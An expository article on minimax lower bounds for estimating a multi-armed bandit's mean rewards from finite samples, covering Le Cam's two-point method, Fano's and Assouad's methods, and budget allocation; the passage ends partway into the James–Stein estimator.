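# Lower bounds on the error of estimating a bandit's expected rewards from finite samples

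## What is being estimated, and in what sense is the error irreducible?

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs are random and whose average payoffs are unknown. William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933, with medical trials in mind. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how mice and people learn, had people choose which of two levers to pull on a machine that paid out at random. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, the machine's name played on "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Web companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts and recommend news.

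Estimates of a bandit's expected rewards from finitely many samples will have some error, which depends only partly on the method. A lower bound proves that no algorithm, whatever its computing power, has a worst-case error below a stated level. Such a bound is meaningful only once we specify the quantity being estimated and the set of cases considered.

### The bandit and its data

An online shop has two versions of a product page and wants to know which sells better. It shows each version to 100 visitors. A visitor who buys counts as a reward of 1, and a visitor who leaves counts as 0. In truth page 1 sells to 50% of visitors and page 2 to 55%, but nobody at the shop knows this. (Replace visitors with patients and purchases with recoveries, and the example becomes a small clinical trial of two treatments.)

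The pages are the arms of the bandit. In general there are K arms, and here K = 2. Each pull of arm a returns a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, whose mean, μₐ, is the arm's expected reward. Here μ₁ = 0.50 and μ₂ = 0.55. The standard deviation of a single reward, σ, is very close to 0.5 for both pages, as it is for any yes-or-no outcome with nearly even odds. An instance is one assignment of reward distributions to the arms, so if page 2 sold to 45% of visitors, that would be a different instance. The model assumes that today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Lattimore and Szepesvári assign problems where it does to reinforcement learning, the wider theory of learning from rewards.

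The shop's dataset is a list of N = 200 records, each giving the page shown and the reward. The count nₐ is the number of rewards from arm a, and the shop fixed n₁ = n₂ = 100 in advance. Another learner might play adaptively for T rounds, choosing each page based on earlier results, or might inherit old logs with no control over their contents. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) organises the subject around such differences in where the data come from. It also measures error differently depending on whether the goal is to value a policy accurately or to find a good one.

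An estimator is any rule that turns the data into a guess μ̂ₐ of the mean reward μₐ. The obvious one is the sample mean, which here is the fraction of visitors who bought. A neural network trained on the records is also an estimator, and so is a rule that ignores them. If 54 visitors buy from page 1 and 49 from page 2, the sample means are 0.54 and 0.49. Their absolute errors, |μ̂ₐ − μₐ|, are 0.04 and 0.06, and their squared errors are 0.0016 and 0.0036. Squared error makes the algebra easier, and taking the square root at the end gives an error in the units of reward.

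The shop cares about these errors because it has to do something next. A policy π is a rule for choosing arms, which in a bandit comes down to a probability π(a) for each arm. Its suboptimality is the expected reward it gives up per visitor:

suboptimality(π) = maxₐ μₐ − Σₐ π(a) μₐ

Showing everyone page 1 has suboptimality 0.05, and splitting visitors evenly between the pages has suboptimality 0.025. On the data above, a shop that picks the page with the higher sample mean picks the worse page. With 100 visitors per page, this rule picks the worse page about 24% of the time, so its expected suboptimality is about 0.012. The typical error in either sample mean is about 0.05, roughly four times as large. Even a large error in a sample mean adds no suboptimality if the better page still has the higher sample mean, so a bound on estimation error does not by itself imply a bound on suboptimality.

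### Why the worst case

An estimator can be accurate on a single dataset by luck, so statisticians judge it by its risk, the expected error over all the datasets that a given instance could have produced. The sample mean is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) shows is σ²/n. For one page with σ² = 0.25 and 100 visitors, this is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

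Another rule can easily do better at a single instance. The rule "always answer 0.5" ignores the visitors but has no error on page 1, because the true value there is 0.5. Zhang notes in *Lecture 2* (2020) that an estimator that always returns some fixed number has zero risk when that number is the truth, so in general no estimator is best everywhere. The same goes for choosing arms. "Always show page 2" is a perfect policy for this shop and a bad one for a shop whose first page sells better. If a lower bound had to hold for every rule at every instance, it could only be zero.

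One way out is to average the risk over instances, but that needs a probability distribution over the possible means. Rogers objects that a statistician will often not have one. The other way is to take the worst case. An estimator's worst-case risk is its largest risk over a class of instances, and the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can guarantee:

minimax risk = min over estimators μ̂ of [ max over instances of E(μ̂ − μ)² ]

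Rogers reads the formula as a game in which a player commits to an estimator, and an adversary who knows both the estimator and the sample size then picks the mean for which the estimator performs worst. The adversary is there to rule out estimators that do well only because they guessed the right mean, so using this game doesn't require believing that nature is adversarial.

For one page and 100 visitors the game has an exact solution. Let X be the number of purchases, and compare three estimators by expected squared error:

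| Estimator | True mean 0.5 | True mean 0.6 | True mean 0.9 | Worst case, means from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0.5 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| Sample mean, X/100 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 |
| (X + 5)/110 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

The last rule estimates the rate as if ten extra visitors had come and five of them had bought. It has the lowest average risk of any estimator when the true mean follows a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on one half. Its risk is also the same at every mean, so any estimator with a smaller worst-case risk would have a smaller average risk too, which is impossible. The minimax risk is therefore about 0.0021, and its square root is about 0.045. If the true rate could be anything from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee a typical error below 4.5 percentage points from 100 visitors.

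A minimax figure means very little without its class of instances. If the shop knew for certain that every page sells to between 45% and 55% of visitors, always answering 0.5 would have a worst-case squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, the same as the sample mean's. Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010), in *Minimax Theory*, accordingly speak of the best possible performance under given assumptions. Minimax risk is a suitable measure of what is impossible, but it can be a poor guide to which estimator to use. In the table, the minimax rule has a modestly lower error than the sample mean near one half, but more than twice its error at 0.9. Lattimore and Szepesvári similarly caution that exactly minimax bandit policies may fail to take advantage of easy instances.

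### Three things called irreducible

Even if the shop knew that μ₁ is exactly 0.50, it could not be sure whether the next visitor to page 1 would buy. This remaining uncertainty is called reward noise. Its variance, σ² = 0.25, does not shrink as more visitors arrive, because it depends on the page and its visitors rather than on what the shop knows. Reward noise does not directly reduce a policy's value, which depends only on the means, but it makes the means hard to learn.

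Estimation error is the gap between μ̂ₐ and μₐ at a given sample size, and it shrinks with more data. Going from 100 visitors to 10,000 cuts the typical error of the sample mean from 0.05 to 0.005. The squared error falls as 1/n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many visitors. With only 100 visitors, however, no algorithm can reduce the typical error below a certain minimum.

Suppose the shop also has a page 3 that it has never shown to anyone. Unless some assumption ties its mean to the other two, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, and its squared error can be as large as 0.25. More visitors to pages 1 and 2 don't reduce this missing-arm error, however many there are, but even a few visitors to page 3 would start to. The same problem arises in practice when someone uses old data to estimate how well a new policy would do.

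Machine learning's terms for these distinctions can mislead here. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from inherently random effects, such as a coin toss, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. Their example of the latter is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds, as for the coin, but could find the answer in a dictionary. The same probability can therefore reflect either kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a probability of one half for heads, but after a hundred tosses of each, the observer would have learned a good deal about the second coin's bias and nothing about the first's, which was already known.

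Reward noise is aleatoric and estimation error is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, following common usage, also call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible, so by that convention most lower bounds are about "reducible" error. Collecting more data does reduce estimation error, but at a given sample size some of it remains whatever algorithm is used. From here on, "irreducible" mostly means this remaining error in the estimated means.

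An arm missing from the data does not fit the convention that epistemic uncertainty is reducible. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example that is easy to restate in bandit terms. One arm pays 0 or 1 according to a fair coin toss on each pull. Another arm always pays the same amount, either 0 or 1, decided in advance by a hidden fair coin toss. All the data come from the first arm and carry no information about the second, so the uncertainty about the second arm's next reward stays at one bit at every sample size. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew the result of the hidden toss could predict the reward perfectly, and a single pull of the second arm would remove it. Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty should be split into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere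 can remove. The example is deliberately extreme, and Young acknowledges that earlier critics had already separated the source of an uncertainty from its reducibility. Still, the proof shows that anyone who calls an uncertainty "reducible" needs to specify which data would reduce it.

Even what counts as reward noise depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that recording an extra feature can make two overlapping classes separable. If the shop recorded whether each visitor came from a price-comparison site, some of the apparent noise might become predictable, but the shop would have to estimate more quantities from the same 200 records. The plain bandit model has no such features, and σ is part of the instance.

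### How far apart two instances are

Lower bounds rest on instances that have different means but produce similar data, and they need a measure of "similar". Take a page whose mean might be 0.50 or might be 0.55, and let P and Q be the distributions of the data in the two cases. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

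The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. If the two means are 0.50 and 0.55, the distance for a single visitor is 0.05. For 100 visitors, the event whose probability differs most between the two cases is "53 or more purchases". Its probability is about 0.31 if the mean is 0.50 and 0.69 if it is 0.55, so the distance is about 0.38. This distance limits how well any rule can tell the two cases apart, but it follows no simple formula as the sample grows.

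The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is easier to handle. It is the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions, with the expectation taken under the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

For continuous rewards, an integral replaces the sum. Logarithms are natural. If the true mean is 0.50, each visitor who leaves adds log(0.50/0.45), about 0.105, to the evidence for 0.50 over 0.55, and each visitor who buys subtracts about 0.095. The average gain, about 0.005 per visitor, is the KL divergence. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so the divergence is not strictly a distance.

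For two Gaussian distributions with means μ and μ′ and the same variance, Lattimore and Szepesvári give the formula that most of the later calculations use:

KL = (μ − μ′)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 0.5 and means of 0.50 and 0.55, the Gaussian divergence is also 0.005, so Gaussian formulas work well enough when the purchase probability is near one half. The divergence grows with the square of the gap between the means, so halving the gap cuts the evidence per visitor to a quarter.

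KL divergence also adds up over independent samples, because probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. A hundred visitors give 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. Over the same hundred visitors, the score's random fluctuation has a standard deviation of about 1, twice the expected gain, so the evidence will quite often favor the wrong answer. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds the total variation distance here by 0.5. The true value is 0.38, so the bound is looser, but it is easy to compute by hand.

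In a bandit with fixed counts, the rewards from arm a contribute nₐ(μₐ − μₐ′)²/(2σ²) to the divergence between two Gaussian instances in which that arm has means μₐ and μₐ′. When nₐ = 0, this contribution is zero however far apart the two means are. If the instances also differ only in arm a, the whole dataset is equally likely under both, so rewards from the other arms cannot help distinguish them.

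## Why can no algorithm learn one arm's mean exactly?

Suppose the shop knows that page 1 sells to either 50% or 55% of visitors and wants to find out which. After 100 visitors, its best rule is to answer "55%" if 53 or more of them bought, and "50%" otherwise. That rule is wrong about 31% of the time at either rate, and every other rule is wrong at least that often at one of the two rates. So no estimator can reliably come within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate from 100 visitors. If one did, the shop could pick whichever rate was nearer the estimate and be right more often than the best rule allows.

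Statisticians call this argument Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) applies it to models with hidden variables and describes it as finding two "well-separated parameter values" whose data are nearly indistinguishable.

### From estimation to testing

Suppose an arm gives Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ and a mean of either m − d or m + d. A learner sees n rewards, whose joint distribution is P under the lower mean and Q under the higher one. The learner also knows σ and both candidate means, which can only make the problem easier, so any error that remains here also remains when the mean could be any number.

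Given an estimator μ̂, build a test that answers with whichever candidate is nearer to μ̂. When this test is wrong, μ̂ is nearer to the false mean than to the true one. The two means are 2d apart, so μ̂ must be at least d away from the truth. As Rogers puts the step formally, the estimator misses by d or more at least as often as the test errs. Markov's inequality then turns a probability into an average: a non-negative quantity that reaches d with probability p has an average of at least pd. Therefore

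E|μ̂ − μ| ≥ d × (probability that the test errs)

and the same holds for squared error with d² in place of d.

Let E be the event that the test answers "m + d". The test errs with probability P(E) when the mean is the lower one, and with probability 1 − Q(E) when it is the higher one. These two probabilities sum to 1 − (Q(E) − P(E)), and Q(E) − P(E) can't exceed TV, the total variation distance between P and Q. So the sum is at least 1 − TV, and the larger error probability is at least (1 − TV)/2.

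It remains to bound TV, which is where Pinsker's inequality comes in. Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, lists it beside the data-processing inequality, and the second gives a short proof of the first. Pick the event whose probabilities under P and Q differ most, and call these probabilities p and q. Now throw away all the data except whether this event happened. The data-processing inequality states that no processing of the data can increase the KL divergence, so

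KL(P‖Q) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Subtracting 2(p − q)² from the right-hand side gives a function of q that is zero at q = p and has slope (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the slope is never positive when q < p and never negative when q > p. The function's minimum is therefore zero, so KL ≥ 2(p − q)² = 2TV², or equivalently TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For n Gaussian rewards with means 2d apart, the divergence is n(2d)²/(2σ²) = 2nd²/σ². Pinsker's inequality gives

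TV ≤ d√n/σ

The choice of d is ours, and it involves a trade-off. If the two means are far apart, the learner can easily tell which is right, and if they are very close, a wrong answer costs almost nothing. Setting d = σ/(2√n) makes TV at most 1/2, so every test errs with probability at least 1/4 at one of the two means. Multiplying by d and by d² gives the basic bounds on the worst-case error:

E|μ̂ − μ| ≥ σ/(8√n)  and  E(μ̂ − μ)² ≥ σ²/(16n)

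*Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026) uses the same inequality for absolute error in a much harder problem, estimating a distance between two probability distributions.

With n = 100 and σ = 1, the two means are 0.1 apart and the expected absolute error is at least 0.0125. The sample mean's expected absolute error is σ√(2/(πn)), or about 0.080, more than six times the bound. Its expected squared error is 0.01, compared with a bound of 0.000625. The bound shrinks at the right rate, since both it and the sample mean's absolute error halve when n quadruples. But the gap is too large to rule out an estimator that does much better than the sample mean.

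### The exact constant

No estimator can do better in the worst case. Most of the gap comes from loose steps in the proof, which can be tightened one at a time. *Statistical Decision Theory in Thermodynamics* (Hasegawa, 2026), a physics paper that uses Le Cam's method, drops Markov's inequality. Any estimate's squared distances from the two means sum to at least 2d², so even an estimate on the correct side of the midpoint usually has some error. Counting that error doubles the bound, and choosing the best d brings it to 4σ²/(27n). *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021) also replaces Pinsker's inequality with the exact total variation distance between two Gaussians. The table gives each bound as a multiple of σ²/n.

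| Argument | Multiple of σ²/n | Squared error at n = 100, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers: two means, with an exponential bound on test error | 0.046 | 0.00046 |
| Two means, Markov and Pinsker, d = σ/(2√n) | 0.063 | 0.00063 |
| Hasegawa: no Markov step, best d | 0.148 | 0.00148 |
| Han: exact total variation, best d | 0.332 | 0.00332 |
| Normal prior of growing width | 1 | 0.01 |

Even Han's version is too low by a factor of three, because an estimator that must handle only two possible means has an easier task than one that must handle any real number.

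The last row drops the restriction to two means. Suppose someone draws the mean μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ before the rewards arrive. The lowest average risk that any estimator can have under this prior is its Bayes risk. Kandasamy, in *Lower Bounds*, shows that for squared error the best estimator is the average of μ given the data, and that the Bayes risk is the variance that remains:

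Bayes risk = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

An estimator's worst-case risk is at least as large as its average risk, so the minimax risk is at least as large as this Bayes risk for every τ. With n = 100 and σ = 1, the Bayes risk is 0.005 for τ = 0.1, 0.0099 for τ = 1, and 0.009999 for τ = 10. As τ grows, the prior contributes less information, and the Bayes risk approaches σ²/n. The sample mean's risk is σ²/n at every μ, so the minimax risk for squared error is exactly σ²/n.

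The same prior also gives a lower bound on absolute error. Given the data, μ has a normal distribution, and its expected distance from the centre of that distribution is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. This approaches σ√(2/(πn)) as the prior's variance grows, so the 0.080 above is the smallest worst-case expected absolute error that any algorithm can achieve.

Both methods rely on the same idea. Wu (2020) remarks in *Information-theoretic methods for high-dimensional statistics* that all the lower-bound techniques in the course work by bounding the minimax risk from below by the Bayes risk for a well-chosen prior. Le Cam's method uses a prior that puts half its weight on each of two means. This prior is crude, but using it requires only the divergence between two distributions, which is often all anyone can calculate in harder problems.

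### Yes-or-no rewards

The shop's rewards are 0 or 1, and here the sample mean is not quite the best estimator in the worst case. Consider estimators that add a imaginary purchases and a imaginary non-purchases to the data, so that X purchases from n visitors give the estimate (X + a)/(n + 2a). If the true rate is p, the squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

[ np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)² ] / (n + 2a)²

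Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the numerator equals a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p). Choosing a = √n/2 makes the second term vanish, and the risk no longer depends on p at all. The estimator is then

μ̂ = (X + √n/2) / (n + √n)

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every p. At n = 100 this is the rule (X + 5)/110 from earlier, and it is minimax at every n for the same reason, with a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior in place of Beta(5, 5).

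The sample mean's risk, p(1 − p)/n, peaks at 1/(4n). The minimax rule reduces this worst case by about 17% at n = 100, but by only 2% at n = 10,000. It does so by pulling estimates towards one half, where the rewards are noisiest. With 100 visitors, it beats the sample mean for rates between about 29% and 71%. With 10,000 visitors, that range shrinks to between 43% and 57%, which is one reason few people object to using the sample mean. The Gaussian problem allows no such gain, because the noise is the same at every mean and the range of means has no middle to pull towards.

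### Asking for high confidence

An estimator with an average error of 0.08 can still occasionally be off by 0.3. If occasional large errors are unacceptable, a more useful guarantee may be that the estimate is within a fixed margin s of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the mean is. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024) adapt the two-point method to this kind of guarantee in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*.

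An estimator with that guarantee would yield a test that errs with probability at most δ at each of two means slightly more than 2s apart. The two error probabilities sum to at least 1 − TV, so TV must be at least 1 − 2δ. Pinsker's inequality is no use for small δ, because √(KL/2) reaches 1 as soon as the divergence reaches 2, and total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. Ma and colleagues turn instead to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays informative however large the divergence is. With n Gaussian rewards it leads to

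s ≥ σ √( log(1/(4δ(1 − δ))) / (2n) )

For small δ, the margin must grow like σ√(log(1/δ)/n). *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) gives an upper bound of the same form for Gaussian rewards, whose sample mean is within σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) shows that for any estimator and any margin η, there is a Gaussian mean at which the estimator is at least as likely as the sample mean to be too high by η or more, or at least as likely to be too low by η or more. *Lecture Notes* (2019), on robust statistical learning, starts the proof with two Gaussians whose means are −η and η. If the true mean is η and the estimate is zero or less, the estimate is too low by at least η. If the true mean is −η and the estimate is above zero, it is too high by more than η. These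 are the two errors of a test between the Gaussians, and their probabilities sum to at least twice the sample mean's probability of being too high by at least η, so one of them must be at least as large as that probability. With n = 100, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the sample mean's probability is about 16%. The sample mean attains this bound, so comparing two means is enough to get the exact constant.

For errors in both directions together, the widening prior gives the matching result, and the smallest possible margin is the sample mean's own. With n = 100 and σ = 1 the figures are:

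| Allowed failure probability δ | Two-point lower bound | Smallest possible margin | Simple upper bound for the sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.196 | 0.272 |
| 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.258 | 0.326 |
| 0.001 | 0.166 | 0.329 | 0.390 |
| 0.000001 | 0.249 | 0.489 | 0.539 |

Making failures fifty times rarer, from 5% to 0.1%, widens the margin by a factor of about 1.7, so keeping the margin fixed takes only about 2.8 times as many rewards. These figures assume Gaussian tails. The sample mean does far worse at high confidence when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common.

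The number of rewards needed to make a decision also depends on a logarithm. Kandasamy shows that distinguishing two Gaussian means that differ by Δ, with an error probability of at most δ either way, takes at least (2σ²/Δ²) log(1/(4δ)) rewards. For rates of 50% and 55% and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 322 visitors. The best test needs about 1,080, so 100 visitors are too few.

### What the proof covers

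The argument applies to any estimator, however it computes its answer. Ma and colleagues allow every measurable function of the data, which excludes only functions too irregular for their errors to have well-defined probabilities. A faster machine can't beat the bound, because the bound already covers functions that no computer could evaluate in the lifetime of the universe. It also covers randomised estimators. A coin toss made by the algorithm has the same distribution under both means, so it adds nothing to the divergence between them, and Wu notes that for convex losses such as squared error, averaging out the coin toss never makes an estimator worse. Information from outside the n rewards does help, such as more rewards or a good reason to rule out some of the possible means.

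The best-known bound on estimation error, the Cramér–Rao inequality, doesn't cover biased estimators in its simplest form. It states that the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter. For n Gaussian rewards the Fisher information is n/σ², so the bound is σ²/n. Hasegawa compares this with 4σ²/(27n) and concludes that Le Cam's method is weaker by a constant factor but applies to estimators with any bias. That generality matters much more than the constant, because the minimax rule for the shop is biased, and its squared error at a rate of one half is 0.00207, below the 0.0025 that the Cramér–Rao inequality gives there for unbiased estimators. More general versions of the inequality allow for bias, but their bound depends on how the estimator's bias changes with the mean,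 so deriving a limit that holds for every estimator takes a further step.

An example in Kandasamy's lecture shows that bias can reduce the error for some means but increase it for others. Multiplying the sample mean by a constant α gives an expected squared error of (1 − α)²μ² + α²σ²/n. With n = 100, σ = 1 and α = 0.9, the error is 0.0081 when μ = 0, compared with 0.01 for the sample mean. It stays below 0.01 as long as μ is within about 0.44 of zero. The error is 0.0181 when μ = 1 and just over 1 when μ = 10, and it has no upper bound if μ can take any value.

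The lower bound guarantees that each estimator does badly at some mean, but that mean can depend on the estimator, so the bound doesn't show that a given estimator does badly on a given arm. The two means in the two-point proof can be anywhere on the line, so every interval of length σ/√n contains a mean at which the estimator's expected absolute error is at least σ/(8√n). An estimator that always answers 0.5 is perfect when the mean is 0.5, but no estimator can be nearly perfect throughout an interval of that length. For the shop, with σ = 0.5 and 100 visitors, the interval from 50% to 55% has this length. Any estimator has an expected error of at least about 0.6 percentage points at one of those two rates, but the proof doesn't identify which one, and the shop's estimator may do well at page 1's true rate of 50%.

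## What changes when there are many arms to estimate?

A learner with K arms makes K estimation errors, and the smallest error any method can guarantee depends on whether we measure their total or the largest one. Suppose the learner draws m rewards from each arm, with m fixed in advance, for a total of N = Km, and all rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

### Total error and largest error

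The minimax risk for the total squared error, Σₐ(μ̂ₐ − μₐ)², is exactly Kσ²/m. The sample means achieve this because each contributes σ²/m. The matching lower bound comes from drawing each arm's mean independently from the widening normal prior of the one-arm proof. One arm's rewards then carry no information about another arm's mean, so the bound is K times the one-arm bound. With 1,000 arms, 100 rewards from each and σ = 1, the total is 10, or 0.01 per arm, the same as for a single arm.

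The largest error, maxₐ|μ̂ₐ − μₐ|, grows with the number of arms. Each sample mean in this example has a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 46 of the 1,000 estimates are off by more than 0.2, and about three are off by more than 0.3. With a single arm, the estimate would be off by more than 0.3 about once in 370 attempts.

A short calculation shows how fast the largest error grows. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of 2K exponentials, one for each arm and each sign of its error. Each of these has expectation exp(λ²σ²/(2m)). Taking logarithms, the expected largest error is at most log(2K)/λ + λσ²/(2m), and the best choice of λ gives

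E maxₐ|x̄ₐ − μₐ| ≤ σ√(2 log(2K)/m)

where x̄ₐ is the sample mean of arm a. In the example this is 0.39, and the true value is about 0.34.

IISc's *Minimax risk for GLM*, a lecture on estimating the mean of a Gaussian vector, proves that the sample mean is exactly minimax for every "bowl-shaped" loss, meaning that no estimator has a smaller worst-case expected loss. A loss is bowl-shaped if, for every level c, the errors with loss at most c form a convex set that is symmetric about zero. Total squared error and largest error are both bowl-shaped. The proof uses the widening normal prior again, together with Anderson's lemma. By that lemma, moving a centred Gaussian away from zero never makes it more likely to land in a symmetric convex set, so the learner can't reduce its expected loss by moving an estimate away from the average of μ given the data.

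| Arms K (m = 100, σ = 1) | Minimax total squared error | Minimax expected largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.34 |

Going from 10 arms to 1,000 requires about 3.3 times as many rewards per arm to keep the largest error the same. In general, the number of rewards per arm, m, has to grow like log K, where K is the number of arms, so the whole dataset has to grow like K log K.

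### Fano's inequality

The exact answer depends on special properties of the Gaussian. Fano's inequality doesn't give the exact constant, but it works for many other problems. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s to study errors in communication. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving impossibility results and arguably still the most versatile.

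Le Cam's two-point method can't produce the log K factor, so the proof needs to use many instances at once. Two instances are hardest to tell apart when they differ in only one arm. The other K − 1 arms are then irrelevant, and the method gives the one-arm bound again.

With K arms, we can define K instances, where instance v gives arm v mean d and every other arm mean 0. We pick V at random from the K possibilities, and the learner knows everything except V. If every estimate is off by less than d/2, only arm V has an estimate above d/2, so the learner can identify V. The probability that the largest error is at least d/2 is therefore no smaller than the probability that the best guess of V is wrong.

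How often is that? Before the data arrive, the uncertainty about V is log K. The data remove some of it, and the average amount removed is the mutual information I. Two questions would settle whatever uncertainty remains. The first is whether the learner's guess is right, and the answer is worth at most log 2. The second, which arises only when the guess is wrong, is which of the other arms is correct, and the answer is worth at most log K. Therefore log K − I ≤ log 2 + P(wrong) × log K, which rearranges to Fano's inequality:

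P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log K

The mutual information is at most the largest KL divergence between any two instances. Any two instances differ by d in exactly two arms, and each arm contributes md²/(2σ²) to the divergence, so I ≤ md²/σ².

Setting d = (σ/2)√(log K/m) makes I at most a quarter of log K. With 16 or more arms, log 2 is also at most a quarter of log K, so the guess is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Therefore, for every estimator there is an instance where, with probability at least 1/2, its estimate of some arm's mean is off by at least (σ/4)√(log K/m).

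For K = 1,000, m = 100 and σ = 1, d is 0.131. The information is at most 1.72 and log K is 6.91, so P(wrong) is at least 1 − (1.72 + 0.69)/6.91, or about 0.65. In the worst case, any estimator therefore has an error of at least about 0.066 on some arm, with probability at least about 0.65. The expected largest error of the sample means is much higher, at 0.34, so the bound has the right dependence on K and m but a poor constant.

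Part of the slack is easy to remove by comparing every instance with one reference distribution instead of comparing instances in pairs. Scarlett and Cevher usually prefer this method. The natural reference here is the instance in which every mean is 0. Each of the K instances differs from it in only one arm, so the bound on the information halves, and the margin at the same probability of 0.65 rises to 0.093. Scarlett and Cevher call choosing the instances "somewhat of an art". There should be many instances, and they should produce similar data but be far enough apart that confusing them causes a large error.

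### Assouad's method

The K instances above are a bad choice for total squared error, because the squared distance between any two of them is 2d² however many arms there are. Assouad's method instead uses 2ᴷ instances, in which each arm's mean is either −d or d, independently of the others. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) describes this as turning one estimation problem into many binary tests. Each arm's test is the two-mean test from the one-arm proof, and total squared error is a sum over arms, so the lower bound is K times the one-arm bound. With the crude constants it is Kσ²/(16m). With Han's it is 0.332Kσ²/m, which is 3.3 in the example, where the true value is 10. Assouad's method suits losses that are sums, when each arm's mean can be changed independently. It gives a weak bound on the largest error, because it implies only that the largest error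 is at least the average error, which loses the log K factor.

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) derives all three methods from one theorem. Le Cam's "convex hull" method, which compares averages of several distributions instead of single ones, already covered both the two-point method and Assouad's. Fano's method was separate because it measures similarity by KL divergence rather than total variation.

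### Splitting a budget between noisy and quiet arms

Equal sample sizes are inefficient when some arms are noisier than others. Suppose the learner divides N samples among the arms, drawing nₐ from arm a, whose rewards have standard deviation σₐ. The smallest squared error the learner can guarantee for arm a is σₐ²/nₐ, so choosing the counts is an optimisation problem.

The sum of these variances is minimised when nₐ is proportional to σₐ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σσₐ)² ≤ (Σσₐ²/nₐ)(Σnₐ), so the sum is at least (Σσₐ)²/N, and these counts achieve that bound. The largest variance is minimised when nₐ is proportional to σₐ². It is at least the average of the variances weighted by nₐ/N, which is Σσₐ²/N for any counts. Counts proportional to σₐ² make every arm's variance equal to this average, so they achieve the bound.

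With two arms, σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 3 and N = 400:

| Rule | n₁, n₂ | Sum of variances | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 200, 200 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Proportional to σₐ | 100, 300 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Proportional to σₐ² | 40, 360 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

The last rule gives the same sum of variances as equal counts for any noise levels. These formulas have no log K factor because "largest" here means the largest of the K expected errors, which is a weaker requirement than having every estimate accurate on the same dataset.

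A learner rarely knows the noise levels beforehand. In *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) give the example of polling customers about new products. A few votes are enough for products that customers mostly agree on, and many more are needed for the others, but the pollster can only learn which products divide customers by asking them. An earlier algorithm, GAFS-MAX, by Antos, Grover and Szepesvári, samples each arm in proportion to its estimated variance while giving every arm at least √T of the T pulls. Carpentier and colleagues instead pull each arm twice, then repeatedly choose the arm with the largest ratio of an upper confidence bound on its variance to its number of pulls so far.

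Ignoring logarithms, both approaches come within about T^(−3/2) of the ideal largest error. That ideal shrinks only as 1/T, so with a large budget, not knowing the noise levels adds relatively little error. The guarantees get much worse if one arm's rewards vary far less than the others'. Carpentier and colleagues use a sharper confidence bound to remove this weakness for Gaussian rewards, and their experiments show that the shape of the reward distributions matters as well as the variances.

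### Shrinking the sample means

The sample means are minimax for total squared error, but with three or more arms another estimator beats them at every instance. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that such an estimator exists, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein gave a simple one. Write v = σ²/m for the variance of each sample mean and S = Σx̄ₐ² for the sum of their squares. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every sample mean by the same factor:

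μ̂ₐ = (1 − (K − 2)v/S) x̄ₐ

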